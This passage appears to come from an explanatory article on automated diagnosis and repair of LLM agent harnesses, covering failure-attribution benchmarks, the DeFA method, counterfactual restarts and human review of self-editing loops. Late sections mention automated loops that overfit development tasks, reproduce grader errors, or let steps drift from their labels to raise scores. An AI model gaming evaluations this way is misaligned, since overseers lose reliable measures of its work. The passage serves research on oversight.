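| Ranking paragraphs | A prompt had room for about 3,000 words | Rarely for one paper, but a search through thousands of papers still needs ranking |
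| Adding missing context in brackets | The model saw paragraphs in isolation | No, if the model receives the whole paper |
| Prompt imitating a textbook | The model followed plain instructions poorly | Probably not, as Reppert and colleagues had predicted |
| Demonstrations | The prompt didn't make clear what a good answer contains | Probably, since tailored prompts still raised recall for Li and colleagues |
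| Asking about each trial separately | A paper may report several trials | Probably, since Elicit often struggled with such papers in Lagisz and colleagues' tests |

Refinements that deal with the question or the paper have lasted better than those that deal with the limits of text-davinci-002. A developer can't always tell in advance which kind a refinement is, and removing an obsolete step means running all the test cases again.

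Reviewers can also find errors with less effort, and without seeing the steps, by comparing two tools' answers. In Helms Andersen and colleagues' study, Elicit or GPT-4o made an error on 20 of the 90 items, but both made the same error on only one. GPT-4o's errors were mostly in running text, and Elicit's were mostly in tables. A reviewer who compared the two sets of answers and reread the paper wherever they differed would have caught 19 of the 20. This works only when the tools make different errors, which is less likely if both run on the same model.

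## 2023–2026: automating diagnosis and repair

Reppert and colleagues ended their paper by predicting that models would one day run most or all of the refinement loop, writing the decompositions, analysing the errors and changing the programs. They listed six developments this would require. By late 2026 researchers had built systems that run the whole loop, but the diagnoses that guide the repairs are still often wrong about which step failed.

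Most of these systems repair agents, which differ from Ought's programs. An agent here is a model that chooses an action, such as running a command or searching the web, reads the result, and repeats until it decides it has finished. In ICE, "agent" meant only whatever performed a subtask. The prompts, tools and checks that developers put around the model are its harness.

### The six developments

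1. Faster iteration, until programmers could improve a program many times a day. Models can now do the rounds themselves. In *AutoSaddler* (2026), a model takes a small batch of failed runs, reads their traces, patches the harness, and compares the traces from before and after the patch. People read traces slowly. The experts whom Yeonjun In, Sungchul Kim and colleagues (2026) hired for *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* took about 31 minutes to annotate a failed run of some 33 steps.
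2. More complex decompositions. Runs have become longer, largely because models now choose the steps. The coding agent that Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* took 61 steps on average to attempt one software repair, and no developer had laid out that sequence.
3. Tools that lead faster from a wrong result to its source and to a possible fix. Developers can now record traces in shared formats such as OpenTelemetry. What they record matters. According to *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), the TraceElephant benchmark showed gains of up to 76.5% in finding failures when traces included what each agent had received, and not only what it had produced. ICE recorded both from the start.
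4. Tools that models can use, so that they can learn to diagnose and repair. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTracer*, trained a small model to trace failures. It beat much larger models by up to 18.18% on one benchmark, and its feedback improved existing multi-agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%.
5. Less separation between designing a program and running it. The system in *TTHE* (2026) revises its harness while it works on a batch of tasks, without learning whether its final answers are correct. Ought's loop always had a gold standard.
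6. Distillation and other ways to make long decompositions cheaper. Laboratories now train small models on the written reasoning of large ones, as DeepSeek did in January 2025 with its R1 model. This saves money, but the small model writes its reasoning as one text instead of in separate calls.

### Naming the step that failed

Finding the failing step is the hardest part of the loop to automate. The usual benchmark for it is Who&When, from 2025, which contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, which is the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

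Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, compared eight methods on these runs. The simplest gives a model the whole trace and asks for the step. Their own method, DeFA, splits the diagnosis into several kinds of call:

1. A model shortens long messages and works out how the agents' messages pair up, such as a search request and its result. Ordinary code then links every such pair in the trace.
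2. The model goes through the run one segment at a time, with summaries of the other segments, and adds a link wherever a later step uses something from an earlier one.
3. It lists the steps that may violate the task's requirements.
4. For each of these, it traces where the faulty information came from and which later steps adopted, amplified or corrected it.
5. A final call compares the candidates. It judges whether a correct alternative was possible at each point and whether that would have turned failure into success, then names the step, the agent and the type of error.

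In one run, the task was to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent fetched a table at step 12, a second agent compared the rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. The table put *Demon Slayer* tenth in the domestic ranking, but the second agent had left it out and included the film just below it. DeFA traced the error from step 19 back to step 16, the step the experts had also marked.

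All results in the table use the same model, GLM-5.2. The last column covers 300 text-only runs from a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*. *Who&When Pro* made 12,326 failed runs by replaying the start of a successful run exactly, inserting an error and letting the run fail. The position of the inserted error serves as the label.

| Method | Who&When: right agent | Who&When: exact step | Who&When: within three steps | Pro: exact step |
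|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace in one call | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% | 69.7% |
| One step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% | 64.3% |
| ErrorProbe | 59.8% | 43.5% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| CockpitHAT | 63.6% | 42.9% | 65.2% | 72.0% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% | 80.3% |

Splitting the diagnosis into steps nearly tripled the share of exact answers on Who&When, even with a 2026 model. It made much less difference to finding the error's approximate location. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the single call came within three steps of the error more often than DeFA did (72.8% against 69.0%). Three steps is a wide margin, though, since many runs in such benchmarks have fewer than ten.

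Every method scores much higher on Who&When Pro, probably in part because an inserted error stands out in a run that was otherwise going well, while a natural failure may contain several doubtful steps. The scoring rules also accept more than one answer for some runs. The scores on natural failures are therefore a better guide to how well these methods would work for developers.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) set the harder task of finding every error in a trace, not only the decisive one. Four annotators with software debugging experience marked 841 errors in 148 traces and sorted them into types such as invented tool results and repeated calls. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on identifying both the type and location of errors. Newer models may do considerably better than this early 2025 result.

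### How well people agree

A perfect score on Who&When requires always choosing the step its experts chose, but experts often disagree. For each of 289 failures, In and colleagues had three specialists independently mark every step they thought had caused it. Of the steps anyone marked, 56.1% had one vote, 27.8% had two and 16.2% had all three. These shares imply that if one expert marked a step, the chance that a given second expert had also marked it was about 48%. DeFA's 52.7% may therefore be close to the agreement one could expect from another person. The comparison is rough because these experts could mark as many steps as they liked.

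Some disagreements were about strategy. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. Such disagreements were less likely with Ought's programs, because a developer had given each step a particular question to answer. When an agent picks its own steps, the person reading its trace has to decide what each step should have done.

Yeonjun In's team concluded from this disagreement that poor scores on earlier benchmarks came from the benchmarks, not the models. This is only partly convincing. They had models rank the suspicious steps and compared the rankings with the experts' votes, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The best single model scored 0.79 on short, automatically designed systems, where a random ranking scored 0.31, and 0.44 on longer, hand-built ones, where a random ranking scored 0.13. Models clearly do better than chance,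 but their rankings of the longer runs are still far from the experts'.

### Causes and symptoms

Agreement with people doesn't prove that a step caused the failure. Shen and colleagues tested this by restarting an agent from the middle of its own failed runs. The agent was a small open model working on software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. For 47 failed runs, they rebuilt the state of the computer after various steps and let the agent continue from there many times, 331 times per run on average. The share of continuations that succeeded estimates V(t), the agent's chance of success after step t. The loss at a step is

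drop(t) = V(t − 1) − V(t)

In an invented run of five steps, the values might be:

| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Drop | – | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.10 |

The drops add up to 0.60, the agent's chance of success at the start, and step 3 accounts for three-quarters of that total. If the first error message appears at step 5, a judge reading the transcript may well name step 5 instead.

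Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, each judged the 47 runs, and in 26 of the 188 judgments the model found no mistake. Of the 162 steps named in the rest, 107 (66%) showed no drop, and only 7 had the largest drop in their run. A human annotator labelled some of the same runs. Shen and colleagues tested 10 of the steps the annotator labelled, and 5 showed no drop, but 10 steps are too few to tell whether people do better than the models. Restarting the agent at the point chosen from the measurements raised its expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at a step labelled by a judge lowered it slightly.

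These results weigh against using such labels to decide when to restart an agent. They matter less for repairing a harness, because V depends on the agent's own habits. If an agent misreads a certain kind of file every time, its chance of success is already low before it opens the file, so V barely falls when the misreading happens. A judge who names that step has found the mistake that a developer most needs to fix, but the label counts as a miss.

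Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue more generally that labeling a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. They want researchers to restore the agent to the suspected point, change only the history it sees, and let it continue. In DeFA's final call, a model imagines this experiment without running it.

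The experiment is hard to run because a saved state can omit something that affects the outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states that were identical by their checksums. The restored copies all agreed with one another, but at the higher of two simulated rates of tool failure, 20 of the 24 states behaved differently from the original run. The saved states had left out the position in the stream of random numbers that determined when a tool failed. Ought's developers had an easier job because they only had to restore a step's prompt to rerun it.

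### From a diagnosis to a repair

Deng and colleagues also used DeFA's diagnoses for repair. They passed them to Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from recorded runs into a skill, a reusable set of instructions for later tasks. Accuracy on test tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's own pipeline. Both versions learn from traces, so the gain comes from the better diagnosis. The gain held whether a person or a model had written the initial instructions. People still had to provide tasks on which somebody could tell success from failure.

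Other systems rewrite the harness's code. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a loop that tests candidate edits raised the pass rate of the model MiniMax M2.5 from 42.2% to 53.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The loop kept three edits, which a programmer could review in a few minutes. One made the model create the required output file early, another handled malformed content in its tool calls, and the third redirected it after a long stretch of tool use without progress.

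HarnessFix, the system in *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026), is the closest to Ought's division of labour. One model converts the raw trace into steps linked to the code behind them. A second finds the step responsible for each failure and groups similar failures. A third writes a patch for each group, and a fourth checks that the patch stays within its intended scope and reduces the fault without causing unacceptable new ones.

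An optimizer that uses only the final answer's score can work without diagnosing failures, because it can try many versions of every prompt and keep the combination that scores best. But as Stuhlmüller and Byun had warned, nothing then ensures that each step still does what its label says. A step labelled "list the trial arms" may come to output whatever helps the next step.

Diagnosis doesn't remove the danger of fitting a program to its development cases. An overview of the field, *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), warns that unrestricted edits easily memorize development tasks, and automation makes it easy to try many edits. Suppose a loop scores 100 edits that have no effect, each on 50 tasks that the agent solves half the time. If the results are independent, the best edit will seem to add about 18 percentage points by luck. Results on real tasks vary less, since Shen and colleagues'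 agent solved 77 of 150 tasks every time and 28 never. Still, a loop that runs all night needs a held-out test set more than a developer who tries five prompts does.

An automated loop might also rewrite a correct program to reproduce an error in the gold standard, whereas Ought's developers noticed some of these errors while grading. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out faults in the evaluator and the computing environment before blaming the agent. It proposes that software rank the likely failing steps and retrieve similar cases, that a human reviewer accept, revise or decline each diagnosis, and that the software's proposal and the reviewer's decision be recorded separately.

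### Whether a person can still follow

Reppert and colleagues hoped that people could always understand, in principle, how a model had solved a task, even if machines did almost all the decomposition and supervision. The systems that rewrite instructions or code partly fulfil this hope, because their changes are text that a person can read, compare with the previous version and undo, unlike changes to a model's weights.

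One person would need roughly 370 hours, or nine working weeks, to go through all the failures of Shen and colleagues' agent, which failed in about 32% of its 1,200 ordinary runs. This estimate assumes the pace of the experts who annotated 33 steps in 31 minutes. A loop may also produce that many runs again after each edit. In practice people will read a sample of the failures or a model's account of them. Such an account can be easy to follow but describe a symptom as the cause, giving a false explanation of why the program changed.

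*Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) describes two systems, Agentic Harness Engineering and HarnessX, that record the reason for each change and its expected effect, then check the change against later traces and task results. A reviewer can read these predictions far more quickly than the traces, and a failed prediction suggests where to start reading. A successful prediction doesn't prove that the recorded reason was correct, because the change may have helped in some other way.

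The check is weaker when the program changes during use. The system in *TTHE* uses a model as judge to choose among revisions, without access to correct answers. To understand how the system reached a result, a person would need the trace and the version of the harness that was used, and would have to decide whether the judge was right to choose that version.
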